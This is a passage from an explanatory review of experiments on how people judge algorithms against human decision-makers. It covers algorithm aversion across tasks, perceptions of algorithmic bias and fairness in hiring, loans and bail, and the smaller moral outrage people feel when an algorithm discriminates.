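| Driving passengers | 8.88 | 52% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.68 | 45% |
| Selecting recipes | 7.87 | 61% |
| Matchmaking | 6.33 | 75% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.52 | 76% |

For the three most serious tasks, 51% of people chose the algorithm, compared with 71% for the other three. Filiz and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that people would think harder when more was at stake and notice the algorithm's better odds, which for medical scans meant ten fewer misreadings in every hundred. They call the result a tragedy because people were most likely to reject the better option where failure would do the most harm.

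Students chose the algorithm more often for matchmaking than for MRI scans, although finding someone a partner is one of the most subjective tasks on Castelo and colleagues' list and diagnosing a disease is one of the most objective. This is hard to explain with a simple divide between objective and subjective tasks. The students knew the success rates, so their choices may have depended on the stakes rather than on how capable they thought the algorithm was. The comparison is only suggestive, since there were about 24 students per story, and another study that Filiz and colleagues cite found that the size of the consequences made no difference.

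### Beliefs and actual ability

Formulas may be very good at tasks that seem subjective. On Castelo and colleagues' list, people ranked predicting whether an offender will commit another crime as more subjective than playing the piano and only slightly less subjective than composing a song. Yet in 1928, Ernest Burgess's simple count of factors predicted parole failure better than prison psychiatrists did. People also put predicting students' performance in the more subjective half of the list, although statistical models have long done this better than admissions staff.

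The mistake is understandable, because judging someone's character feels like a matter of intuition. But a formula can make predictions without intuition if it is based on records of many earlier cases and has a clear outcome to predict, such as whether someone returned to prison or passed a course. Both are available in criminal justice and education. How a task feels to the person doing it is therefore a poor guide to whether an algorithm can do it, and relying on that feeling may lead people to refuse help with the judgments that experts find hardest.

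People's beliefs about what algorithms can't do seem to lag behind the technology. In 2016, Lee's participants had good reason to question whether software could judge the tone of a phone call. But Lee expected fewer tasks to be seen as "human" over time, as had already happened with speech recognition, and thought algorithms might soon assess applications or social interactions as well as people could. In Jabarian and Henkel's large hiring experiment, AI interviews led to more job offers, although most of the recruiters surveyed had expected the interviews to be of lower quality.

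### Reactions to newer AI

If beliefs about ability explain the divide, it should narrow as people get used to chatbots that write songs and discuss feelings. There are some signs of this. Antoniou cites a 2024 study by Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen that found little aversion to algorithms in either finance or dating, the two subjects of the earlier Facebook ads. Antoniou's own experiment found no clear aversion either, but even its opinion-based questions were far less subjective than choosing a song, because each had an accepted answer that at least 70% of academic economists had endorsed.

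Language models' answers have changed too. In mid-2024, Bo and colleagues asked eight models how much they would trust a human expert or an algorithm with Castelo's tasks. All eight favoured the human on average, and the gap tended to be larger on tasks where people had also shown a larger gap. When they repeated the test in January 2026, five of six newer models showed no significant average gap, and the sixth, GPT-5, slightly favoured the algorithm. The newer models may have learned from more favourable writing about AI, but their developers had also changed much else, so this is weak evidence about people's attitudes. The average across all tasks also doesn't show whether the difference between objective and subjective tasks has shrunk.

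People value emotional support less when they believe it comes from AI, even when the AI does it well. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones did, but that people felt less heard when they learned a message came from AI. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,000 people received AI-written replies to their emotional experiences, and only the label, human or AI, varied. They found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had sent them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, which suggests that people wanted somebody to care about them and were not just doubting the AI's skill.

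## When do people think an algorithm is less biased than a person?

People who expect prejudice may prefer a judge that ignores who they are, though people who want sympathy have a reason to prefer a human. Pethig and Kroenung tested whether women are more willing to let an algorithm evaluate them when the human alternative is a man. In each of three studies with Americans recruited online, they varied the sex of the human evaluator.

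In the first study, unemployed people who were looking for work chose whether an algorithm or a human research assistant would estimate their chances of finding a job. In the second, people imagined that they had lost their job in the pandemic and were applying for one they had long dreamed of. These are the shares who chose the algorithm:

| Participants | When the human was a man | When the human was a woman |
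| --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployed women (76) | 66% | 39% |
| Unemployed men (42) | 60% | 71% |
| Women, imagined application (164) | 46% | 25% |
| Men, imagined application (226) | 26% | 36% |

Women chose the algorithm more often when the human was a man, by 27 percentage points in the first study and 21 in the second. Men chose it more often when the human was a woman, but only by 11 and 10 points, and neither of those differences was statistically significant.

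The first study was small. With about 38 women in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 49 points.

The second study has a different problem, which is that Pethig and Kroenung added participants after their first result was not significant. They had planned to stop at 500, but after they removed people who failed their checks, only 119 women remained. Of these, 44% chose the algorithm over a man and 31% chose it over a woman. They then recruited 200 more people, and the difference became significant. With samples of these sizes, adding data in this way raises the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 7%. The final result is still convincing, since chance alone would produce such a large difference only about 4 times in 1,000. The original sample had also shown a 20-point difference when it included women who had missed only a question about the company's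 claims.

In the third study, people imagined applying for a role in a new unit of their own company. Women rated the algorithm as more objective than a male manager (relative algorithmic objectivity of 0.60) and slightly less objective than a female manager (−0.27). This difference accounted for a little over half of women's stronger preference for the algorithm when the manager was a man, though this mediation result was only marginally significant.

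Pethig and Kroenung attribute the women's choices to stigma. They argue that women know others may think less of them at work, and that a male evaluator reminds them of this. But the men's ratings of objectivity followed much the same pattern. Men's ratings of relative algorithmic objectivity were 0.35 when the manager was a woman and −0.34 when the manager was a man, a change of 0.69 points compared with 0.87 for women. The study is too small to show whether those changes differ. Perhaps men and women each suspect the other sex of favouring its own.

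Expecting human bias also didn't make algorithms popular. Only a third of all participants in the second study chose the algorithm, and in the third study even women with a male manager leaned slightly towards the human.

### One belief, two verdicts

An algorithm may seem safer than a prejudiced man because people believe that algorithms apply the same rules to everyone and ignore individual circumstances, a belief called decontextualisation. In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* (2021), Bonezzi and Ostinelli examined decisions with unequal outcomes for men and women or for different racial groups. Participants were less likely to see bias in these decisions when an algorithm had made them than when a human had. The participants thought that the algorithm, unlike a human, would have treated everyone alike.

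Members of stigmatised groups shared the belief that algorithms are less biased than people, although they had the most to lose if it was wrong. Bonezzi and Ostinelli also found that this belief led people to endorse the stereotypes behind discrimination and made them less willing to act against potentially discriminatory outcomes.

The same belief can make people think worse of an algorithm. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, asked 199 people about a company that was promoting or laying off half its workforce. Participants rated the process 4.92 out of 7 for fairness when managers chose the workers and 4.21 when an algorithm did (d = 0.50). The gap was similar for promotions and layoffs.

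Participants guessed that the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did, about 7.5 compared with 6, and that it gave just as much attention to figures such as hours worked. But they thought it gave less attention to leadership skills, attitude and potential. Newman and colleagues argue that people expect an algorithm to reduce these qualities to numbers and fail to account for how they fit together.

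Decontextualisation can lead people to see an algorithm as either objective or biased. Suppose Maria and Tom work at the same rate, finishing two projects a month. Tom works on projects all year and finishes 24. Maria's manager asks her to spend three months training recruits, so she finishes 18. The firm's algorithm promotes everyone who has finished at least 20, so it promotes Tom but not Maria.

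Two of their colleagues hear about this, and both believe that the algorithm only counted projects. One thinks it wasn't biased, because it had no information about Maria's gender and would also have turned down a man with 18 projects. The other thinks the decision was unfair, because the algorithm had no information about the training and so gave no credit for three months of useful work. Both understand the algorithm correctly, but the first worries about irrelevant facts affecting the decision, while the second worries about relevant facts being left out.

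The colleague who sees no bias may be overlooking how managers assign work. Suppose the firm has 50 women and 50 men who all work at the same pace, and managers ask 10 of the women but only 2 of the men to train recruits. The algorithm then promotes 40 women and 48 men, and the gap comes entirely from the managers' choices. Someone who thinks that equal rules guarantee equal treatment will look for the explanation in the employees, and may conclude that women get less done. This could be how the belief leads people to endorse stereotypes.

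The firm could satisfy both colleagues by having the algorithm divide each person's number of projects by the months they were available. Maria and Tom would then both score 2, and the algorithm still wouldn't need data on anyone's sex. Ignoring who Maria is differs from ignoring what she was doing for three months, even though both papers discuss decontextualisation. Bonezzi and Ostinelli mean that algorithms apply rules regardless of who the person is. Newman and colleagues asked whether a process could put facts into context and assess each one in light of the others. People who assume that an algorithm must ignore both a person's identity and their circumstances, or neither, will overlook designs like this one.

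### Impartial but unfair

Bonezzi and Ostinelli asked about bias and Newman and colleagues asked about fairness, so their findings are compatible. *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024) draws on older research about organisations, in which a fair procedure has to be consistent, accurate and ethical as well as free of bias. An algorithm can therefore seem less biased than a manager but also less accurate, and so less fair overall, as the hiring algorithm did in Lee's study.

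How much less fair an algorithm seems than a person depends on the setting. In their largest experiment, Newman and colleagues asked 1,654 employees of a private university about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. The employees knew that changes to personnel policy were coming, so the proposal was believable. They gave a human team 3.52 out of 7 for fairness and an algorithm 3.35, a very small difference (d = 0.11).

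The kind of information used mattered slightly more to these employees than who or what processed it. They rated the process at 3.58 when it used qualities such as leadership and 3.30 when it used figures such as hours worked. They also rated the human team lower when it used figures, so part of the objection to algorithms is an objection to judging people by numbers.

Two further experiments tested whether more information about the process would make algorithms seem fairer. In one, 197 students read that an employee's performance review would include a video in which the employee could explain the year's challenges and achievements. They were told exactly what the evaluator would consider and that it was trained to assess the videos. They still rated the review less fair when an algorithm did it (3.87) than when a manager did (4.35), and thought the algorithm was worse at putting facts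 into context.

In the other experiment, 213 students prepared for a video interview that they believed could lead to real jobs. On average, they did not consider the algorithm significantly less fair than a human evaluator. Only students who had read what the evaluator would look for rated the algorithm less fair, because this description raised the human's ratings but not the algorithm's. Newman and colleagues conclude that people doubt an algorithm can use the right information well even when it has it. But the description also mentioned facial expressions, posture and tone of voice, and some students may have disliked the idea of a machine studying their faces.

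Adding a human doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In an experiment about yearly bonuses, people considered an algorithm similarly unfair even when a personnel team could adjust its decisions by up to 10%. They were more accepting when the team decided first and could then consult the algorithm. This may be because they want someone to look at the whole case, and a person who can only slightly adjust a number has little reason to do so.

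### The machine heuristic

In most of these experiments, people knew almost nothing about the algorithm, so they had to rely on general ideas about machines. Communication researchers call one such idea the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which someone learns that a machine did a job and infers that the result must be neutral and precise. For example, a reader who learns that software wrote a news report may assume, without checking, that it has no political slant. According to *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic* (2025), the heuristic is one of the theories that researchers use most often to study automated journalism. They usually trace it to work that S. Shyam Sundar published in 2008.

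Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, developed a seven-item scale to measure how strongly people hold this belief, using open-ended answers from 270 people and surveys of 448 and 411 others. They also found six groups of words that people associate with machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. One of Maria's two colleagues would have picked "fair" and the other "rigid".

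A scale can measure how highly people think of machines, but it can't show whether they use this belief as a shortcut. To test that, researchers attribute the same text to a machine or to a person. In journalism, some of these experiments found that readers preferred automated authors, some that they preferred human ones, and some that the stated author mostly made no difference.

In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a tweet on the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. The tweet made a factual claim that was either accurate or inaccurate. People who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic rated the claims as more objective, more accurate and less biased. But across the whole sample, ratings did not differ significantly between the journalist and the bot.

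If the shortcut applies only to machines, it should improve people's ratings of the bot but not of the journalist. The results could mean that people who agree that machines are accurate are more trusting readers in general. Jung and colleagues did find that the people who believed most strongly in machines' accuracy rated the bot and the journalist differently, as the theory predicts, but only in an unplanned analysis. The researchers suggest that people still notice whether a source is human or AI but no longer judge it differently for that reason.

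The shortcut also has a negative version, in which people assume that a machine will do badly. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024) examined which version people use when they think about online content moderation. Fear of AI, political ideology and trust in humans all helped predict which one they used. People who distrusted other humans tended to be more positive about machines.

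### Expecting impartiality to help

In the seven studies of *Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination* (2022), Jago and Laurin found that people tend to assume algorithms discriminate less than humans do, because they think of algorithms as more accurate and less emotional. People were also more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them when they thought they might face discrimination.

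An algorithm's accuracy and lack of emotion do little to prevent bias if the data it learned from already contains prejudice, as it did for Amazon's hiring models. Jago and Laurin point out that algorithms can make discrimination systematic and harder to see.

People who believe that an algorithm is impartial may still not want it to make decisions about them. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying to two companies, one with an experienced personnel manager and one with a sophisticated AI program. On a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to 10 (the AI is more impartial), the average answer was 4.18, but 77% wanted the human to decide about them.

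Participants' explanations suggest that people prefer a human when they expect favouritism to help them. Nearly everyone who chose the AI mentioned its lack of bias. Those who chose the human often hoped to make a good impression, and one objected that the AI "doesn't take into account my charm". On average, participants thought the human gave them a better chance of getting the job.

Claudy and colleagues then varied which way the favouritism would go. They gave 369 people four scenarios about hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans. In each, participants chose between an impartial AI and a human decision-maker who preferred people of a certain race, sex, age or class. The human was chosen by 63% of participants when these preferences favoured them and by 19% when the preferences worked against them. A third group knew that the human was partial but not in which direction, and 63%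 of them chose the AI.

The descriptions said that the program would ignore demographic characteristics, so the experiment measured how much people wanted impartiality, not whether they believed an algorithm had it. In another experiment, which didn't say whether the AI was impartial, 318 people imagined that they managed a shop and were applying for a better position. Some imagined that they worked for a prestigious store and were respected in their industry, while others imagined that they worked for an insignificant one and were looked down on. An AI interviewer appealed to 19% of the respected managers and 41% of the others.

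The share more than doubled, but most of the managers whom others looked down on still preferred a human interviewer. Suspecting prejudice evidently has a weaker effect than knowing about it. These managers may have hoped to win the interviewer over, or doubted that an AI would overlook their store's small size either.

### Past discrimination

Researchers can also compare people who have experienced discrimination with people who haven't. Koch-Bayram, Kaibel and colleagues (2023), in *Click to begin your digital interview*, told 209 American job-seekers that a large corporation wanted feedback on its selection process. They recorded video answers to three interview questions and learned that either an algorithm or a company representative would evaluate them. The job-seekers rated the fairness of the process 3.56 out of 5 with the representative and 3.25 with the algorithm.

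This penalty for the algorithm depended on what had happened to people at work before. Koch-Bayram and colleagues estimated it for people who had experienced less discrimination than average (by one standard deviation) and for people who had experienced more. They repeated the experiment with 302 people in the UK and a different measure of discrimination:

| Algorithm's fairness rating minus the human's | Less discrimination | More discrimination |
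| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | −0.65 | 0.01 |
| United Kingdom | −0.78 | −0.24 |

People who had experienced more discrimination penalised the algorithm less, but they did not see it as reliably fairer than a human. Neither figure in the right-hand column differs significantly from zero. Discrimination seems to narrow the gap mainly by lowering people's opinion of human evaluators. By Koch-Bayram and colleagues' estimates, lower ratings of the human accounted for a little over 70% of the narrowing in both countries, and higher ratings of the algorithm accounted for the rest.

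Sex and ethnicity did not have the same effect as past discrimination. Koch-Bayram and colleagues found no evidence that women or members of ethnic minorities reacted differently to the algorithm, and neither did Newman and colleagues in their first four experiments. The women in Pethig and Kroenung's studies did not favour algorithms in general, but they became more favourable to one when the human evaluator was a particular man. People's reactions probably depend on whether they expect prejudice from the specific evaluator, which sex or ethnicity alone predicts poorly. Researchers can't assign past discrimination at random, though, so people who report it may also differ in other ways, such as how much they trust employers.

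Advertising an algorithm's objectivity may not win these applicants over. In the British experiment, half of the participants read that the company had chosen its evaluator to prevent prejudice and allow objective decisions. The statement did not make the process seem fairer or the company more attractive, even to people who had experienced discrimination, who may have heard such promises before.

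### When algorithms look more biased

People's judgments also depend on whom they compare the algorithm with. The studies above compared it with another person, who may well be prejudiced. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* compared it with the participants themselves and found the opposite pattern. Participants were more likely to think that irrelevant attributes such as race had influenced an algorithm's decisions than their own. Those most prone to overlooking their own biases were the most likely to see more bias in the algorithm than in themselves.

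This fits with the age discrimination study by Lindner and colleagues, in which nearly everyone claimed to be objective. People seem to trust themselves most to be unbiased, then algorithms, then other people, although none of these studies compared all three. A manager with that ranking would welcome an algorithm that checks her colleagues' decisions but resent one that checks her own. However, one practical benefit is that participants were more willing to correct a biased decision when they thought an algorithm had made it than when they thought it was their own.

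An algorithm can also lose its advantage of seeming less biased if it seems too human. Sarial-Abi (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, reports one study of existing data and four experiments on algorithms that discriminate. Members of protected groups, such as racial minorities, responded more negatively when an algorithm seemed to sort people into social categories as humans do. This fits the idea that people think algorithms are less biased because they disregard who someone is. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* suggests that people also think machines lack the motivation to be prejudiced.

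An algorithm can be biased without such a motivation if it learns from people who had one. In an experiment on hiring, Lima (2025) found that explaining this had little or no effect on how people saw an algorithm that discriminated. Participants already considered the discrimination largely unfair and said they would not trust the algorithm to make hiring decisions. The explanation may have changed little because they knew by then that the algorithm discriminated. It could matter more to an applicant who is still deciding whether an algorithm would protect her from bias.

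## How do people react when an algorithm discriminates?

Learning that an algorithm has marked women down might be expected to end anyone's belief in its impartiality. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, found that the belief partly survives. They told 240 Americans about AeonTech, an invented company modelled on the Amazon case, which hired almost no women as software engineers. The cause lay in the first stage of hiring, where either a self-learning algorithm or a personnel specialist gave each applicant one to five stars and systematically gave women fewer. After removing 10 people who failed checks, the researchers compared average ratings from 0 to 100:

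| Rating | Algorithm | Human | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discriminated against women | 80 | 89 | 0.41 |
| Objective | 51 | 25 | 1.04 |
| Had prejudiced motives | 54 | 72 | 0.69 |

People rated the algorithm twice as objective as the specialist for doing the same thing. Participants rated whether it was data-driven, relied on facts and was unaffected by personal opinions, so someone could consistently agree with all of these and still think it discriminated. The algorithm's score of 51 is only the middle of the scale, so participants were roughly undecided about its objectivity and had a low opinion of the specialist's.

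### Anger at the decision

In a second experiment, 804 people read nearly the same story and rated how angry, outraged and disgusted they were. Their ratings averaged 61 when an algorithm discriminated and 73 when a human did (d = 0.42). Bigman and colleagues call this difference the algorithmic outrage deficit. They added most of the participants after a first sample of 240 gave an unclear result, which raises the risk of a false positive. But a gap this large in the full sample is very unlikely to be due to chance.

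Five further experiments found the same difference for discrimination by race, age or sex. The effect size (d) ranged from 0.26 in the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the UK population, to 0.80 in the smallest, 122 people. Small samples are more likely to produce extreme results by chance, so the typical difference is probably closer to 0.26.

Ignorance about computers does not seem to explain why people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates. Among 155 employees of Norwegian financial-technology firms, outrage averaged 6.16 out of 7 when a program had penalised women's résumés and 6.60 when a man in personnel had done so (d = 0.34). The gap was wider among employees who said they knew more about AI, and there was no sign of it among those who said they knew less. Some employees may have overestimated their knowledge, though.

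The same employees wanted much the same response whether the program or the man had discriminated. There was no significant difference in how strongly they wanted the company to apologise, investigate itself and try to hire more women, or in whether they thought it should get rid of the program or the man. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest difference, but it found no sign that milder anger made them less willing to act.

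### Blame for the company

Bigman and colleagues found that using an algorithm gave a company no detectable protection from anger over discrimination. They asked 482 people how angry they were at the company, AeonTech, first when they knew only whether a human or an algorithm screened applications, and again after they learned about the discrimination. Anger rose from 11 to 60 with a human screener and from 24 to 65 with an algorithm. The increase was smaller with the algorithm because people disliked its use from the outset, and the difference in final anger was not significant.

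When 241 people judged two employers side by side, they rated the one with the discriminating algorithm slightly less deserving of blame, punishment and anger than the one with the discriminating human (54 against 60). When both employers hired unusually many women, the one with the algorithm also got less praise and reward (42 against 51).

Bigman and colleagues describe this second outcome as gender equality, but in the story the screener had systematically rated women above men. Some participants may have seen that as discrimination too. Participants judged the employer more negatively when an algorithm had favoured women (28) than when a human had (20), which the researchers did not expect.

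The gap was larger for legal liability. In an experiment with 240 men, agreement that AeonTech was liable for intentional discrimination averaged 49 when the algorithm was responsible and 67 when the specialist was (d = 0.61). Participants had just read that this kind of lawsuit requires proof of discriminatory intent. A juror who doubts that software can intend anything could sensibly assign less liability under that rule, so the result doesn't show that people generally excuse companies when an algorithm discriminates. Lima and colleagues point out that direct discrimination under European law depends on the grounds for a decision, and the gap might well be smaller under a test like that.

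### Prejudiced motives

Bigman and colleagues attribute the outrage deficit to perceived motive. People get angry at discrimination partly because they think the person responsible dislikes the group, and they are less likely to think this of a machine. In a mediation analysis of the experiment with 804 people, perceived prejudice accounted for the whole difference in outrage.

To test the cause more directly, the researchers varied what people knew about the algorithm's makers. They recruited 964 people in the United States and Canada and analysed the answers of the 783 who passed the checks. Ratings ran from 1 to 7:

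| Who discriminated | Prejudiced motives | Outrage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A personnel specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| An algorithm | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| An algorithm from a firm known for treating women badly | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| An algorithm from a firm run by women and known for equal pay | 3.79 | 4.96 |

The deficit disappeared when the makers seemed sexist. This supports the explanation, but Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply have been angry at a sexist firm. They also suggest that companies could reduce public outrage by employing diverse programmers. If the algorithm still discriminates, that would help the company's image but not the women who were turned down.

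Another experiment fits the explanation less well. The researchers described an algorithm to 801 people, either as forming humanlike tastes and opinions or as working as a mathematical tool. People saw more prejudice in the humanlike one (60 against 46), but outrage was 52 in both groups. If perceived prejudice increased outrage as much as the mediation analysis estimated, the humanlike description should have raised outrage by about 9 points. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people also forgive humanlike machines more readily, which would cancel the increase. That is possible, but the researchers had predicted more outrage at the humanlike algorithm, so motive is at best part of the explanation.

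They don't call the deficit irrational, since algorithms may be less likely than people to discriminate unfairly. But anger based on motive is a poor guide to the amount of harm, because a widely used algorithm with no motive could turn away thousands of applicants where a prejudiced specialist might turn away hundreds.

### Watching the errors happen

An experiment on bank loans seems to contradict all this. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 Americans ten loan applicants, five men and five women. Participants saw a prediction of whether each applicant would repay, guessed whether it was right, and then learned what had happened. Half the participants read that the predictions came from a credit analyst, and the other half read that they came from a statistical model.

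Every participant saw six correct predictions and four wrong ones, so the biased and unbiased versions were equally accurate. Each error was a prediction that a borrower would default when that person had in fact repaid. In the unbiased version, the errors fell on two men and two women. In the biased version, they fell on all four women who had repaid, and every prediction about a man was correct.

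At the end, participants rated the model's predictions as less fair than the analyst's (d = 0.33). They also said they understood the model less well (d = 0.41) and were less willing to have their own bank use it (d = 0.53), although both groups had seen the same information. Before the first error, ratings of the two had not differed significantly.

Ratings of fairness and accuracy fell after the first error. In the biased version, they fell further for the model than for the analyst (d = 0.43 for fairness and 0.71 for accuracy). In the unbiased version, the drops did not differ significantly. Mok and colleagues conclude that people punish an algorithm more than a human for a biased mistake.

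The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the overall gap. The difference was significant in one version and not in the other, but that is weak evidence that the two differences are unequal, especially with about 45 people in each of the four groups. With four errors among ten shuffled applicants, the first error comes at about the second applicant on average, which is too early for anyone to recognise a pattern. If people were reacting to bias, the reaction must have built up as they saw more applicants.

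Many participants may never have noticed the bias. Only 4 of the 44 classifiable comments on the analyst mentioned unfairness, compared with 8 of the 34 on the model. Two people who had watched the analyst wrongly reject every creditworthy woman praised the analyst as fair. By contrast, one participant called the model's different treatment of men and women "striking".

### Anger and fairness

The two sets of results concern different reactions, which makes them easier to reconcile. Suppose a parking machine charges drivers from one district double because of a faulty setting, while an attendant at another car park does the same out of spite. A bystander could think both charges equally unfair but be angrier at the attendant. Bigman and colleagues found something similar at AeonTech. After learning about the discrimination, people rated the hiring process about equally unfair whether the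 algorithm (18 out of 100) or the specialist (20) had done the screening.

The studies also differed in how people found out about the bias. Participants in the AeonTech study were told outright that the screener had systematically given women lower ratings, and a person who does that looks prejudiced. Participants in the loan experiment had to infer the bias from individual cases. People could see four wrong predictions about women as a rule if a model made them, but as a run of misjudgments if a person did. They might therefore be quicker to suspect bias in the model, even if they would be angrier at an analyst they knew to be biased.

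The loan experiment also drew attention to accuracy by offering participants a bonus for guessing which predictions were right. Participants watched the model make one error after another, and earlier experiments found that people lose confidence in algorithms under these conditions. The AeonTech story included no record of the screener's successes and failures. To separate these explanations, researchers could show all participants the same ten loans, tell half the participants about the pattern, and ask everyone about both anger and fairness.

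### Favouring one group or another

People's reactions may also depend on whom the algorithm favours. To test this, Lima and colleagues had 598 Americans read about an algorithm that recommended applicants for job interviews and 595 read about one that recommended defendants for release on bail. Some learned that their algorithm treated demographic groups equally. Others learned that it favoured either historically marginalised or historically privileged groups among people with similar qualifications or criminal records. A comparison group received no information about how the algorithm treated different groups.

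The table shows how far each description moved the average rating from that of the comparison group, on seven-point scales:

| Rating | Hiring: equal | Hiring: favours marginalised | Hiring: favours privileged | Bail: equal | Bail: favours marginalised | Bail: favours privileged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness | 0.67 | −0.55 | −1.44 | 1.14 | −0.85 | −1.09 |
| Trust | 0.44 | −0.23 | −1.24 | 0.88 | −0.59 | −0.92 |
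| Objectivity | 0.41 | −0.66 | −1.51 | 0.57 | −0.98 | −1.18 |
| Support | 0.59 | −0.34 | −1.43 | 0.81 | −0.90 | −1.27 |

Telling people that an algorithm treats groups equally raised their fairness ratings in both settings, and more for bail than for hiring. It should have changed little if they already assumed equal treatment, so people seem to suspect some bias in an algorithm they know little about, at least in the courts. For hiring, they still rated the undescribed algorithm closer to the equal one than to the one that favoured privileged groups.

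Lima and colleagues summarise the size of these effects with partial eta-squared. This statistic compares the variation linked to one factor, here the description of the algorithm, with the variation that remains unexplained:

partial eta-squared = variation linked to the factor / (variation linked to the factor + unexplained variation)

Suppose two people rate an equal algorithm 5 and 3, and two others rate a biased one 3 and 1. The group averages are 4 and 2, and the overall average is 3. Each person's group average is 1 away from the overall average, and the squares of those distances add up to 4. Each rating is also 1 away from its own group's average, so those squares also add up to 4. Partial eta-squared is 4 / (4 + 4), or 0.5.

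For fairness in hiring, the two sums were about 360 and 1,541, so the figure was 360 / 1,901, or 0.19. It was also 0.19 for objectivity, 0.14 for trust and 0.17 for support. By a common rule of thumb, 0.14 or more is large. In the bail study, the figures were 0.24 for fairness, 0.18 for objectivity, 0.16 for trust and 0.20 for support.

Participants of all political views gave the equal algorithm similar ratings. In hiring, the more liberal people were, the more they trusted and supported an algorithm that favoured marginalised groups. In the bail study, political differences were not reliable, but participants who did not identify as white rated this kind of algorithm between 0.8 and 1.1 points higher than white participants did on all four measures. There was no such racial divide over hiring.

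These divides, with a partial eta-squared of 0.02 or 0.03, are much smaller than the effect of the descriptions. Lima and colleagues attribute the divides to different beliefs about who is marginalised. When asked which groups were marginalised, liberals were more likely than conservatives to name racial minorities, and in the bail study white participants were less likely than others to name them. This fits the explanation, although people may also name more groups because they already favour policies to help those groups.

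### Bad reasoning or general disapproval?

Objectivity ratings fell along with fairness ratings, even though most of the objectivity items concern logic. Participants may have concluded from the bias that the algorithm reasoned badly, since treating two equally qualified applicants differently means giving weight to something irrelevant. Or they may have disliked the algorithm and rated it lower on every question.

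The hiring results fit the first reading better. Participants rated the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups 0.66 points lower on objectivity and 0.55 points lower on fairness than the undescribed algorithm. They also rated it lower on trust and support, but those differences were smaller and could be due to chance. More liberal participants supported it more but did not reliably rate it as more objective. If the objectivity items measured only general approval, objectivity ratings should have tracked support more closely.

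The bail results are harder to interpret. Everyone read the same description, yet white participants rated the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups about a point less objective than other participants did. Participants' approval or disapproval of the algorithm seems to have affected their answers about whether it was logical, but the two groups may instead have disagreed about the facts. Someone who believes that police arrest Black people too readily may also believe that criminal records exaggerate their risk, and so find it logical for an algorithm to correct for this.

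The ratings of AeonTech's screeners suggest that the wording of the question also matters. People strongly agreed that the discriminating algorithm discriminated, but gave it a middling score for relying on data and facts. Asking whether an algorithm uses data seems to invite less moral judgment than asking whether it is "rational and objective".

Researchers could test for general approval by asking people about a scholarship lottery, which treats all applicants alike but doesn't analyze them. If people who like the lottery also say it rests on logical analysis, the scale mostly measures approval. If they call it fair but not logical, the scale can separate fairness from logic, and low scores for a biased algorithm probably do reflect doubts about its reasoning.

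### Explaining where the bias came from

Most of these participants were judging discrimination against other people. Members of the affected group may react differently. In the British sample of 1,503, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a human did, but among women the difference was small and could have been due to chance. Bigman and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

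Sarial-Abi and co-author Verdiana Giannetti studied only members of the affected groups and varied what they knew about the cause. In each case below, an algorithm had disadvantaged the participants' own group, and they rated the organisation from 1 to 7:

| Participants and setting | Explanation | With the explanation | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| African Americans, hospital face recognition | Unrepresentative training data | 3.24 | 4.04 |
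| African Americans, car insurance | A stand-in for race, such as a postcode | 1.81 | 2.34 |
| Women, university courses | Factual historical data about women | 4.66 | 4.11 |

The first two explanations made people think worse of the organisation, and the appeal to historical data made them think better of it. The researchers think that statistics about a group seem more neutral than sorting people into social categories as a person would. Both the settings and the explanations differed, so the rows can't show how the three explanations would compare for the same decision.

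The milder reaction to statistics is worrying, because the distinction means little to the person who loses out. Suppose an employer's algorithm marks women down because women on average take more leave. A woman who never takes leave gets the same low score whether the algorithm uses her sex directly or infers it from her hobbies. Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that algorithms can lead people to endorse stereotypes, which suggests that people might come to accept an accurate average as a good reason to reject an individual.

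In another of the experiments, 191 women rated a company at 2.53 when its hiring algorithm was biased against women and 3.55 when it favoured them. The belief that the algorithm had used stereotypes of women accounted for about a fifth of this difference. Most of the women's reaction seems to have come from the outcome itself or from something the researchers did not measure. None of the experiments included a human decision-maker, so they can't show whether affected groups are less angry at algorithms than at people.

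General information about injustice has had mixed effects. In the study of 1,193 people, Lima and colleagues told some participants that courts or employers had long discriminated against marginalised groups. In the bail study, this information lowered ratings of how fair bail decisions are by about half a point, so participants had taken it in. It did not change their ratings of any of the algorithms.

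Lima's separate hiring experiment, with 716 people, suggests that an average across participants can hide opposite reactions. After learning about past discrimination in hiring, participants from historically advantaged groups became more negative about a discriminatory algorithm, while those from disadvantaged groups became more positive. Perhaps people from disadvantaged groups concluded that the algorithm was no worse than the employers it would replace.

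People also react differently when the biased decisions in the training data are their own. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) found that participants saw more bias in algorithms trained on their decisions than in themselves. At AeonTech, the human was a stranger whom an audit had caught marking women down, so participants had good reason to suspect prejudice. Few people suspect themselves of prejudice, and they may judge their own decisions by their intentions but the algorithm's by the results.

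## When does the public support decisions made by algorithm?

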